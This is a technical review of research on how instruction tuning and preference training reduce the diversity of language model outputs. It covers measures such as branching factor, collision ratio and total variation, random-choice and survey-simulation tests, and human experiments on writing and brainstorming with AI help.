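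Token entropy still gives some indication of semantic diversity. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), which covers mathematics, coding, sentence completion and stories, found that higher entropy per token went with greater semantic diversity. But the relationship was nearly three times as steep in fine-tuned models as in base models. The same difference in entropy therefore corresponds to different amounts of semantic diversity in base and fine-tuned models, so a fall in entropy after tuning doesn't directly measure how much semantic diversity was lost.

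### The branching factor

The most thorough comparison of base and tuned models by entropy comes from Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*. They divide the sequence entropy H by the length of the answer in tokens, N, and define

branching factor = exp(H / N).

A model's possible answers form a tree that splits at each token. The branching factor is the number of branches each split would have if all splits were the same and the tree kept the same effective number of endings. Even a branching factor of 1.2 gives a 100-token answer about 80 million effective versions, although most of them might differ only in wording.

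To estimate the branching factor, Yang and colleagues sample 50 answers per prompt at temperature 1. For short answers, they compute the entropy at every token. For long ones, they save computation by using −log p of the sampled tokens instead. The expected value of −log p at each step is that step's entropy, so the two averages converge over a long answer. In their tests, about 20 tokens were enough. They then average over the 50 answers and exponentiate the result.

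The estimate tends to be too low because a limited sample misses rare continuations that lead to uncertain text. Yang and colleagues also sample with a top-p of 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. This sets the entropy to zero wherever one token has 90% or more, which probably happens much more often in tuned models. Because models divide text into tokens differently, a branching factor of 2 in one model family is not comparable with 2 in another. The ratio between a base model and its tuned version is more reliable.

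For Llama 2 and Llama 3, the base models typically had a branching factor two to five times that of the tuned versions. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where it could be as large as 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the tuned one. OLMo 2 had the smallest reduction. In another open training pipeline, the branching factor on story prompts fell from 4.05 in the base model to 2.35 after SFT and 2.17 after DPO.

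The gap can also be very small. On science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 1.28 for the tuned version. The low temperature explains some of this, and solutions to a set problem may have little room to vary.

In both base and tuned models, the branching factor usually falls as the answer goes on. To test whether tuning causes this, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an answer with random ones. In both kinds of model, the branching factor jumped and then generally fell again as the model continued. They conclude that the branching factor falls as a model conditions on its own text, and that tuning lowers the starting level and steepens the early fall.

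This makes length a problem here too, because a model that writes longer answers will have a lower average branching factor even if it is no more predictable at any given point. Yang and colleagues compared models trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models at equal lengths on exam questions, and found that the imitation-trained models still had lower branching factors.

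Yang and colleagues also tried to produce the narrowing in a model that had not been tuned. The base version of Llama 3 70B wrote most of each answer, but a small tuned model supplied the next word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. The branching factor dropped quickly, and most of the interventions came early. Yang and colleagues infer that tuning steers a model onto predictable paths that already exist in its base version, much as Fortier and colleagues concluded from their metaphors about time. However, the small model supplied words where the base model was undecided, so some of the drop may come just from removing those choices.

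The branching factor's correlation with distinct-n was positive, negative or absent, depending on the model and task. Yang and colleagues explain this with two hypothetical cases. A model that splits its probability evenly between two near-synonyms has a branching factor of 2 but gives nearly identical answers. A model that puts 99% on one token and 1% on another has a branching factor close to 1, even if the second token leads to a completely different answer. The second case is a less convincing example of high diversity between samples, because the rare answer has only about a 15% chance of appearing among 16.

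All these comparisons treat the base model as the standard, but *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) found that text from the base models OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo had lower entropy, given the preceding text, than their training data. This held across model sizes, text lengths and sampling methods. Some diversity is therefore lost before any alignment, and comparisons with the base model don't measure that loss.

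### Progressive conditional surprise

Many companies do not release their models' probabilities, which rules out these measures for much of the commercial market. The measure from Khoriaty and colleagues avoids this problem, because its probabilities come from a separate base model and the tested model only has to supply text. Their score uses just the last point of a curve. For the k-th answer, r_k, the curve is

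a_k = −log₂ p(r_k | prompt, r₁, …, r_{k−1}) / number of bytes in r_k.

The first point, a₁, is the surprise of an answer under the scoring model given only the prompt, and the curve falls if the answers are alike. Khoriaty and colleagues average the curve over many random orders, because some answers are more surprising than others wherever they appear.

The measure was tested on artificial sets of ten answers, with Qwen2.5-3B as the scoring model. The coherence C is 2^(−s), where s is the average surprise of the answers when each answer is scored separately.

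| Set of ten answers | a₁ | a₁₀ | C | Score, C × a₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of one text | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Several kinds of text (recipe, poem, code and so on) | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Random characters | 7.18 | 6.68 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| Coherent and incoherent answers together | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

If every answer were 100 bytes long, the first paraphrase would have 80 bits of surprise and the tenth only 16, compared with 31 for the tenth answer in the varied set. The scoring model can therefore detect a reworded idea to some extent, which token entropy cannot do.

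In a further test, Khoriaty and colleagues gave the scoring model sets of 20 short pieces about rain, each set written in one to ten formats. The surprise of the last piece rose steadily with the number of formats, from 9.3 to 77.8 bits. But formats such as a haiku and a legal disclaimer are easy to tell apart, so the test does not establish that the measure can count different plots among stories in the same style.

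The last row of the table shows a bigger problem. The set that mixed sense with nonsense scored highest because the coherence term did not lower its score enough. Base models go off task more often than tuned ones, so this flaw could inflate their scores and exaggerate the measured fall from 0.48 for the base version of OLMo 2 7B to 0.28 for the fully trained one. The number of answers also matters, because even a varied set becomes predictable with enough examples. Khoriaty and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the whole curve and always comparing models on the same number of answers.

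### Why raising the temperature restores little variety

If tuning only made the distribution more peaked, one might expect a higher temperature to flatten it again. At temperature t, a token with logit z has probability

p_t = exp(z / t) / Σ exp(z′ / t),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The odds between two tokens therefore depend only on the gap between their logits divided by t. Suppose a model can open its answer with either of two sensible tokens, and the second has a logit 10 nats lower. Counting only these two, the second has a probability of 0.00005 at temperature 1 and 0.007 at temperature 2. It has become about 150 times more likely but would still appear in fewer than one answer in a hundred. The gaps of 14 that turn up on random-choice prompts are harder still to overcome.

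The rest of the vocabulary makes the problem worse. Suppose there are also 100,000 unsuitable tokens, each 20 nats below the first. At temperature 1 they share about 0.02% of the probability. At temperature 2 they share 82%, and the second sensible token has about 0.1%. Developers can remove the unsuitable tokens with a cut-off such as min-p, which keeps only tokens that have at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. With the fraction set to 0.1, min-p would remove all the unsuitable tokens in this example, but also the second sensible token.

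Yang and colleagues measured how sampling settings affect accuracy on science and mathematics questions. The last column shows results at a higher temperature and without the top-p limit.

| Model | Branching factor at temperature 0.6 | Accuracy at temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Accuracy at temperature 1, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 1.31 | 78.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 1.28 | 78.5% | 75.9% |
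| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.35 | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 1.31 | 63.0% | 50.5% |

The tuned models were less sensitive to temperature than the base models of the same size, which fits the idea that they have fewer alternatives to sample. Yang and colleagues put the typical change for tuned models at under 10%, but the smaller tuned model lost about a fifth of its accuracy, so temperature did change its answers, and many of the new answers were wrong.

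In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) analyse the effect of raising the temperature on precision (quality) and recall (coverage). At most points in a text, only a small part of the vocabulary is acceptable. They estimate that a strong model puts 90% of its probability on about 0.03% of its vocabulary for programming problems, and on less than 4% for stories. Since a model gives every token some probability, raising the temperature eventually moves more probability to bad tokens than to good ones that had too little.

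In a toy task where the training data contained too few of certain numbers, recall rose with temperature and then fell to zero. On programming problems and stories, it rose little or not at all before falling. Verine and colleagues defined recall on the programming problems as pass@100 minus pass@1, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. This is a rough substitute for recall, since a model that solved every problem on the first attempt would score zero. But the results were similar for the stories, where they compared model text with human text.

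Sampling at a high temperature can spoil an answer through a single token. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B calculates the cost of sports equipment. At one step, the most likely token is 20, which leads to the right total, and sampling 30 instead leads to a wrong one. They trained a small classifier to detect such positions, took the most likely token there, and sampled at a high temperature everywhere else.

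The method's score was the area under a curve of accuracy against distinct-n among the correct answers, plotted over a range of temperatures. On three sets of mathematics problems it scored 0.42, 0.47 and 0.30, compared with 0.38, 0.40 and 0.25 for min-p. At high temperatures, its text also had lower perplexity (average surprise, exponentiated) under another chat model, which was used as a check on coherence. The added variety may be mostly in the wording, since distinct-n cannot distinguish a new solution method from a rephrased one.

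A method that adjusts the temperature according to token entropy did worse, at 0.35, 0.36 and 0.24. High entropy can mean that several continuations are good or that the model fails to identify the right one, and the probabilities alone do not distinguish these cases.

Changing the training increased coverage more than raising the sampling temperature of the finished model. Verine and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on stories with a loss that ignores tokens whose probability under the model is already high enough. Recall rose from 8.9% to 12.6% with almost no change in precision. With an instruction-tuned Llama model, a similar loss raised recall from 4.4% to 26.9%, but precision fell from 83.3% to 57.1%.

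## Tests in which the right distribution is known

Comparing a tuned model with its base model shows only which is more varied. If researchers know how the answers should be distributed, they can also tell whether a model has too little variety or too much. For example, a fair coin should land heads half the time, and a survey records the proportion of people who chose each answer. Texts people wrote for the same task provide a rougher standard.

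### Measuring the distance from a target

The usual measure is total variation distance. If p(a) is the target probability of answer a, and q(a) is the probability that the model gives it, then

TV = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|.

Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into another. If a model outputs heads 95 times in 100, its distance from a fair coin is ½(|0.50 − 0.95| + |0.50 − 0.05|) = 0.45. Flipping a fair coin 100 times would typically give a distance of about 0.04 by chance.

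Some studies use the KL divergence instead:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) log [q(a)/p(a)] = 0.95 log 1.9 + 0.05 log 0.1 = 0.49 nats.

A model that always said heads would score 0.69 nats, or 0.5 on total variation. The highest possible score depends on the target, which makes averages over several targets hard to interpret. Always choosing the same number from 1 to 5 gives a total variation of 0.8, but always answering A when A should appear 70% of the time gives only 0.3.

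Neither distance indicates whether the model is too repetitive or too varied. For that, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers match:

C(q) = Σ q(a)², and R = C(q)/C(p).

A collision ratio R above 1 means the model's outputs repeat more often than samples from the target would, and a ratio below 1 means the outputs are over-dispersed, or too varied. For the coin, R is 0.905/0.5, or 1.81. The next table uses a target of 70% A and 30% B.

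| Model's answers (A / B) | Total variation | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| 30% / 70% | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The model in the last row has exactly the right amount of variety and the wrong answers, so it helps to know both figures.

### Random numbers and games

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1 for a random integer from 0 to 10 until each version had given 1,500 valid answers. They tested the base model, Meta's own instruction-tuned version, and three versions from the Tülu 3 recipe (SFT, DPO and the full pipeline). The base models gave each number fairly equally often. The tuned versions gave 7 too often, and were roughly ten or more times as far from equal proportions on a chi-squared measure. 7 was also the base models' most common answer, as it is for people,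 so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing bias. Among both base and tuned versions, the 70-billion-parameter models were further from equal proportions than the 8-billion ones.

The results changed when West and Potts asked for ten numbers in one reply. At the larger size, all three Tülu versions came closer to equal proportions than the base model did, partly because they avoided repeats. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers usually contain about three repeats, and only about one such sequence in 650 has none. Every tuned model most often produced no repeats, whereas the base models most often produced three. The tuned models' lists would therefore score as more diverse on a simple count of different numbers, even though they were more varied than fair draws usually are.

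In some games, a predictable player is easier to beat. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors against a program that used the model's probabilities to counter its most likely move. In hide and seek, the program searched the model's most likely hiding place. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Llama 3.1 70B version | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
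|---|---|---|
| Ideal random player | 0 | 71 |
| Base | −15 | 51 |
| Tülu, SFT | −21 | 6 |
| Tülu, DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tülu, full | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | −50 | −38 |

In rock paper scissors, base models tended to give their most likely move a probability of about one half, when it should have been one third. The tuned models were even more predictable, especially after a win or a tie.

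West and Potts also found that models with higher scores on a popular benchmark leaderboard did worse at these tasks, and they suggest there may be a trade-off between the two kinds of skill. But every model they compared was a version of Llama 3.1, so the correlation may largely reflect the difference between base and tuned models.

Newer models have the same problem to very different degrees. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models 200 tasks that each required a choice between equivalent options. Half of the tasks involved images. Each model did each task 50 times without reasoning in writing first, and its score was the entropy of its choices as a share of the maximum possible. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time would score 0.29. On the English text tasks, scores ranged from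 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.78 for Kimi K2.5, but Kimi scored only 0.18 in Chinese. The study included no base models, so its results can't show how much of this comes from tuning.

### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

The prompt can also specify the target distribution. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, the researchers told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they swapped the proportions, it always answered B. When the prompt called for 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4, the model always answered 1. On six targets of this kind, it gave the same answer in at least 94% of calls. The instruction affected which answer the model gave, but its answers varied little from call to call.

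GPT-4o appears to have treated the larger percentage as a sign of the right answer, and the logits fit this interpretation. The gap between the two highest logits ranged from 3.75 to more than 16 nats, depending on the target. With no stated proportions, the gap between A and B was 6.5 nats, and adding the 70/30 instruction widened it to 14.75.

When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, without specified proportions, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls. GPT-5.4 was much less predictable: its most common answer, 73, came up in only 11% of calls. It used 59 of the 100 numbers, while 200 uniform random draws would use about 87.

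GPT-4o did far better when asked to give the whole distribution in a single reply, either as a list of 20 answers or as a set of probabilities. The average total variation was 0.03, compared with 0.43 to 0.52 for eight prompts that asked for one answer at a time. The paper describes this as a gap between what a model knows and what it does. These invented targets require little knowledge, though, because the prompt states the proportions and the model only has to repeat or arrange them. The lists also weren't random samples, since ten lists for the same target had almost the same order. Asking for a list of one answer worked no better than ordinary sampling.

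The same paper compares three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. Average total variation rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral v0.3 and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. Mistral's public description mentions SFT but no RLHF, so preference tuning does not seem necessary for the effect.

The base models' prompts included three worked examples and the tuned models' prompts had none, which could have exaggerated the difference in error. To check, the researchers kept the base-style prompt and added the weight changes from tuning to the base model in steps. Qwen2.5's error still rose from 0.20 to 0.46, so the prompt format accounts for only a small part of the difference.

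### Survey answers

Opinion surveys provide a target distribution: people's own answers. *Narrowing the Horizon* lists Murthy and colleagues (2025) among the studies that found less variety in models' output than in people's and identified post-training as a main cause.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tests simulated respondents on 100 survey questions from the American pollster Pew Research Center. GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different personas, each defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The average total variation distance between the pooled answers and the real ones was 0.46. Matching the personas to each question's actual respondents did not reduce the distance (0.48).

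In a smaller test with 50 repeated calls, 57% of persona–question pairs produced the same answer every time. A persona with six attributes stands for many people who disagree with each other, so a fixed answer hides that disagreement, even though a single real person might answer consistently. The distance of 0.46 includes both lost variety and errors about which opinions are common.

When GPT-4o instead estimated the whole population's answers in one reply, the distance fell to 0.22. The prompt did not contain the proportions, so this is better evidence of the model's knowledge than the results with invented targets. Such estimates may still depend heavily on the model. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models how likely a given traveller was to choose each of 300 American airports. Each model's top destinations became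 stable over repeated requests, but different models gave very different distributions. Even the Llama models, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, differed from each other more than any one of them changed when the traveller or the setting changed. Huang and colleagues had no human data for comparison, so they could not tell which model was most accurate.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses the collision ratio to measure variety on its own. It compares the answers of four small Gemma and Qwen models with people's answers, within demographic groups, on three large surveys, two American and one international. For three of the models, the median ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9, which means their effective number of answers was between a third and two-thirds of people's. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, gave answers about as varied as people's, with a ratio between 0.99 and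 1.10, but in the wrong proportions, with a median total variation distance of at least 0.32 from the human answers.

The paper calls these starting models "base" models, although they had already been instruction-tuned. The ratios therefore measure how much the tuned models differ from people, not what instruction tuning changed.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on real survey answers. After about 3,000 examples, all the median ratios were within 10% of 1. Training on fewer examples could move a ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey, for example, rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered. After training on all the training data, the models also had median ratios close to 1 (between 1.01 and 1.08) when compared with respondents left out of training.

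This is good evidence that SFT can teach a model the variety of a population. It is weaker evidence about how SFT affects a chatbot, because chatbot training data is usually meant to demonstrate good answers rather than to sample all the answers people would give in the right proportions. SFT on such data could still narrow a model's output.

### Models that are too varied

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also explains how fine-tuning on a limited sample can leave a model either too repetitive or too varied. Suppose researchers train many copies of a model on different samples from the same target. Let b(a) be the average error in the probability of answer a. Then

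E[C(q)] − C(p) = variance + Σ b(a)² + 2 Σ p(a) b(a),

where E is the average over the copies and the variance is how much their probabilities differ. The first two terms cannot be negative, so they push towards repetition. The last is negative if the model gives too little probability to the target's common answers. If every copy answers 50/50 when the target is 70/30, the three terms are 0, 0.08 and −0.16. The total of −0.08 means that the model is too varied.

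One study trained thousands of small transformers on an artificial language whose probabilities were all known exactly. Models trained from scratch on the least data produced output that was too varied, while the output of most of those trained on more data was too repetitive.

The paper also proves that the difference in collision probability can't exceed √KL(p‖q). SFT trains the model to reduce this divergence from the target, so a model that fits the target closely enough must have about the right variety. The guarantee is weak for long answers because small errors at each token add up over the whole text.

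The evidence of over-dispersion in existing language models comes from programming. The four models each wrote 32 programs per problem, and the researchers compared the structure of these programs with that of human programs that had passed an automatic judge. The ratios below were measured on the same problems before and after fine-tuning on human solutions.

| Model | Ratio before | Ratio after | Outputs that were valid Python, before |
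|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 14% |

Only the two Qwen models started out more varied than the human programmers, and most of their output was not valid Python. The comparison includes all model programs with valid syntax, even those that don't solve the problem, whereas all the human programs were correct. Some of the models' extra variety may therefore come from different mistakes.

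The models also used different default settings. Qwen3.5 4B reasoned in writing before answering, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, which may be why so few of its outputs were usable programs. These results show that a tuned model can be more varied than a human target, but they are weak evidence that it produces too many good ideas.

### Generative monoculture

For open-ended writing, nobody knows the right distribution exactly. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, use human texts that a model probably saw in training as an approximate target. They define generative monoculture as a narrowing of some attribute h, such as the sentiment of a review:

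Dispersion of h in the model's texts < Dispersion of h in the source texts.

The measure of dispersion depends on the attribute. It might be entropy for topics or standard deviation for the running time of programs.

Wu and colleagues had five models write up to ten reviews of each of 742 books, and compared them with ten reviews of each book from the website Goodreads. They scored each review's sentiment from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores for each book. The human averages covered the whole range, but those from Llama-2-chat were mostly above 0.85, so the model praised books that readers had disliked. This is a loss of across-prompt diversity. The averages do not measure how much the reviews of one book differ, which Wu and colleagues measure separately with entropy.

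One programming study compared the sets of algorithms used in correct solutions. It scored pairs of solutions with the Jaccard index, which is the number of algorithms the two share divided by the number of different algorithms they use in total. A solution that uses sorting and binary search and one that uses sorting and recursion would score 1/3, because they share one of three algorithms. GPT-4's solutions covered a narrower range of algorithms than human solutions.

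Wu and colleagues conclude that alignment is the likely cause, and report that changing the sampling settings and prompts did not solve the problem. They do not regard all narrowing as harmful, because the models also wrote correct and efficient code more often than people did.

The book experiment may also overstate the loss. Ten Goodreads reviews come from ten readers with different tastes, but the basic prompt for a personalised review gave no details about the reviewer. Wu and colleagues also discarded generated reviews with unusual perplexity to filter out incoherent text, and this could have removed some sensible but unconventional reviews.

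### From random choices to writing

A model that always picks 7 might still write varied stories, since a story can change direction at hundreds of points. People also favour 7 and avoid repeats, and nobody takes this as evidence that they write alike. Conversely, a model could choose each digit equally often and still reuse one plot.

There is a little evidence that models that sample less accurately from stated proportions also give less varied free-text answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* also reports the entropy of short free-text answers to five survey questions, such as the respondent's occupation or main source of news. The tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B had average errors of 0.34, 0.44 and 0.54 when sampling from stated proportions, and average entropies of 3.9, 2.9 and 1.5 nats on the free-text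 questions. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and this entropy counts two wordings of the same answer as different.

West and Potts also ran a small poetry contest, in which people judged the base model's poem the most original on each of four topics. The contest included only two tuned models, too few to test whether the models worst at random choices also write the least original poems.

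## Human ratings of creativity and variety

A contest between single poems measures how original each poem seems, but it can't reveal whether a model would write nearly the same poem next time. Most ratings of creativity have this limitation, because raters score one text at a time. If c(y) is the rating of text y, the average rating of K texts is

[c(y₁) + c(y₂) + … + c(y_K)] / K.

When readers rate texts one at a time, the average rating is highest if every text is a copy of the best one. Fifty readers could each receive the same excellent story, and all might praise its originality. Only someone who reads several together would notice the repetition. Reward models have the same limitation because they also score each answer separately.

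Most experiments on people who write or brainstorm with AI have human raters judge the individual texts, and use embeddings or word overlap to calculate how similar the texts are to each other. When a study concludes that AI help makes work more creative but less varied, usually only the finding about creativity is based on human judgment.

### How people rate creativity

Psychologists usually define a creative idea as one that is novel and useful. In the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile described in 1982, experts in a field independently rate a group of works. Researchers average the ratings if the experts agree well enough. Many recent studies use ordinary readers instead of experts.

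How far to trust the average depends on how well the raters agree and how many there are. If the scores of any two raters have a correlation of r, the average of m raters has a reliability of

m·r / (1 + (m − 1)·r).

Reliability here is the share of the variation in average scores that comes from differences between the texts rather than from disagreement between raters. With a fairly low r of 0.3, four raters give a reliability of 0.63 and twelve give 0.84. A panel of raters can therefore produce a stable average even if its members often disagree.

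The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which are long established, score people's answers on fluency (the number of ideas), flexibility (the number of kinds of idea), originality and elaboration. Chakrabarty and colleagues adapted these four criteria to fiction as a list of yes-or-no questions that expert writers answer about one story at a time. Flexibility is the closest of the four to diversity, but it refers to variety within one person's work.

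Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) describe the common divergent-thinking tasks in *Generative AI and Creativity*. In the alternate uses task, participants list unconventional uses for an everyday object, such as a brick. In the consequences task, they describe what would follow from an improbable event, such as people being able to fly. Human raters or a program can score the answers.

In the divergent association task (DAT), a person or model lists ten words that are as different from each other as possible. The score requires no raters. It is the average distance between the words' embeddings, multiplied by 100, and people typically score between 74 and 82. The score doesn't measure variety across responses, so a model that always listed the same ten unrelated words would get a high score every time.

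People less often rate the variety of a whole set of outputs directly. Tevet and Berant's crowdworkers did so fairly accurately for short answers but struggled with more than ten at once. Comparing a hundred stories would be much harder, which is probably one reason the experiments described next used software to measure variety.

### Stories written from a model's ideas

For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One group worked alone, one could request a single three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and one could request up to five. Writers could read the ideas but not copy and paste them. About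 88% of those who could request ideas asked for at least one.

Another 600 people rated the stories, usually six per person, on scales from 1 to 9. The novelty score averaged their ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score averaged their ratings of how well it suited its audience, how feasible it would be to develop into a book, and how likely a publisher would be to develop it. Readers saw one story at a time and learned about the AI's role only after giving these ratings. This delay matters because people are biased against creative work they attribute to AI, according to the review *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*.

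Access to one idea raised novelty by 5.4% and usefulness by 3.7%. With up to five ideas, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%, or about 0.3 and 0.45 points on the nine-point scale. Most of the benefit went to writers with low DAT scores, whose stories became about as good as those of high scorers, who gained little. The writers rated their own stories about the same in all three conditions, so self-ratings alone would not have shown the effect.

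Doshi and Hauser report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92 for novelty and 0.89 for usefulness. These figures measure how closely answers to the three questions in each score vary together, not how much readers agree with one another. For example, a reader who finds a story novel also tends to find it original and rare. However, each story had between 9 and 14 ratings, enough to average out much of the disagreement between readers.

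Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its condition, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI-generated idea raised similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72, so offering more ideas did little, if anything, to restore variety. The increases are small on this scale, but they equal 11% and 9% of the 8.1-point range of scores among stories written without AI. This comparison is crude because a range depends entirely on the two most extreme stories.

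Stories by writers who saw an AI idea were also about 5% more similar to that idea than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic, so the writers seem to have anchored on what they read. But anchoring makes stories converge only if the ideas are alike. A writer who closely followed an idea that nobody else received could make the collection more varied.

The experiment used only GPT-4, a tuned model, so it can't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of many people consulting the same model. A base model might also have made the stories more similar.

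### Essays written with a base model and a tuned one

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, came closer to isolating the effect of tuning. They hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay without a model, one with OpenAI's base model davinci and one with text-davinci-003, in random order and on different topics. When using a model, writers could press the tab key to see five possible continuations, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

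Writers relied on the two models about equally. They accepted a suggestion roughly 70% of the times they requested one from either model, and the models wrote about a third of the characters in the finished essays. Greater reliance on the tuned model therefore can't explain the differences below.

| Measure | No model | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of essays on the same topic, by key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
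| Distinct key points, as a share of all key points | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Different five-word sequences, as a share of all such sequences | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Padmakumar and He had GPT-3.5 summarise each essay as a list of about seven key points, so that they could compare arguments as well as wording. They measured similarity with Rouge-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. They grouped similar key points to produce the second row of the table. The share of distinct points depends heavily on how strict the grouping is, but it was lowest for text-davinci-003 at all four levels of strictness they tried.

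The platform recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could separate what people wrote from what the models supplied. The key points that people contributed were equally similar whichever model they used, but the points from text-davinci-003 were more alike than those from davinci. The five suggestions that text-davinci-003 offered at a time were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for davinci. The low per-prompt diversity of text-davinci-003 apparently carried over into the essays through the text that writers accepted, without changing how they wrote the rest.

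This is fairly direct evidence that a tuned model can make a group's writing less varied when a base model does not measurably do so. However, davinci was not the base model of text-davinci-003, so differences in pretraining may have contributed. The experiment also can't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF.

The statistics also leave some uncertainty. The scores for davinci fell between those of the other two conditions on every measure in the table, so the study could have missed a small effect. Padmakumar and He tested essay similarity as if the scores were independent, although each score depends on the other essays on the topic. For the share of distinct key points, they used a permutation test and also found a significant loss with text-davinci-003.

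Brainstorming experiments gave a similar result. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarises a study by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) in which ChatGPT users produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, than users of another creativity tool, but their ideas differed less from one user to another.

Later papers describe the comparison group differently. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes people brainstorming unaided, while *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) also mentions an alternative tool. A tool built to prompt unusual ideas could make its users' ideas more varied than those of people working unaided. ChatGPT users' ideas might then look homogeneous by comparison, even if ChatGPT had not made them less varied than usual.

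### What held up in later studies

A meta-analysis by Holzner and colleagues combined experiments published up to May 2025. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI help scored higher on creativity than people without it (average g = 0.27 over 21 comparisons), but diversity was lower (average g = −0.86). If the scores are normally distributed, the average AI-assisted text would be less distinctive than about 81% of unassisted ones.

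The estimated loss of diversity is much larger than the gain in creativity, but it is based on only six comparisons from four studies. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.33 to −0.40. When Holzner and colleagues left out the most extreme comparison, the estimate shrank to −0.66, and it stayed negative whichever comparison they omitted.

The six comparisons are also less independent than they appear. Two come from Doshi and Hauser's experiment. Another comes from a study that, judging by its title and its entry in the table of included studies, compared people to 60 models rather than comparing people with and without AI help. This leaves three comparisons from two studies, one on research proposals and one on business ideas, both using GPT-4.

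The meta-analysis does not include Padmakumar and He's essay experiment. Holzner and colleagues searched for titles containing words such as "creative" or "idea" and required different people in each condition, and the essay study met neither criterion. The pooled loss is therefore evidence about AI assistance in general, and does not compare writing with a base model to writing with a tuned one.

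A larger experiment suggests that the loss depends on how people divide the work with the model. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. They randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of using the model. Two fellow participants and two outside raters scored each story from 1 to 7 on overall quality, originality, interest, writing and coherence.

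| How the students worked | Story similarity | Genre similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, on the first day | 0.647 | 0.532 |
| Student planned, ChatGPT drafted and edited | 0.710 | 0.533 |
| Student and ChatGPT shared every stage | 0.743 | 0.527 |
| ChatGPT did all stages, student approved or rejected | 0.779 | 0.592 |

Stories were most alike when ChatGPT supplied both the idea and the outline, although these stories also combined the most genres, about 4.1 each compared with 3.5 without AI. A reader judging one story at a time could easily have mistaken its mixture of fantasy, mystery and science fiction for variety across the group. Raters' scores for overall quality changed 0.43 points less favourably than when students shared the work with ChatGPT.

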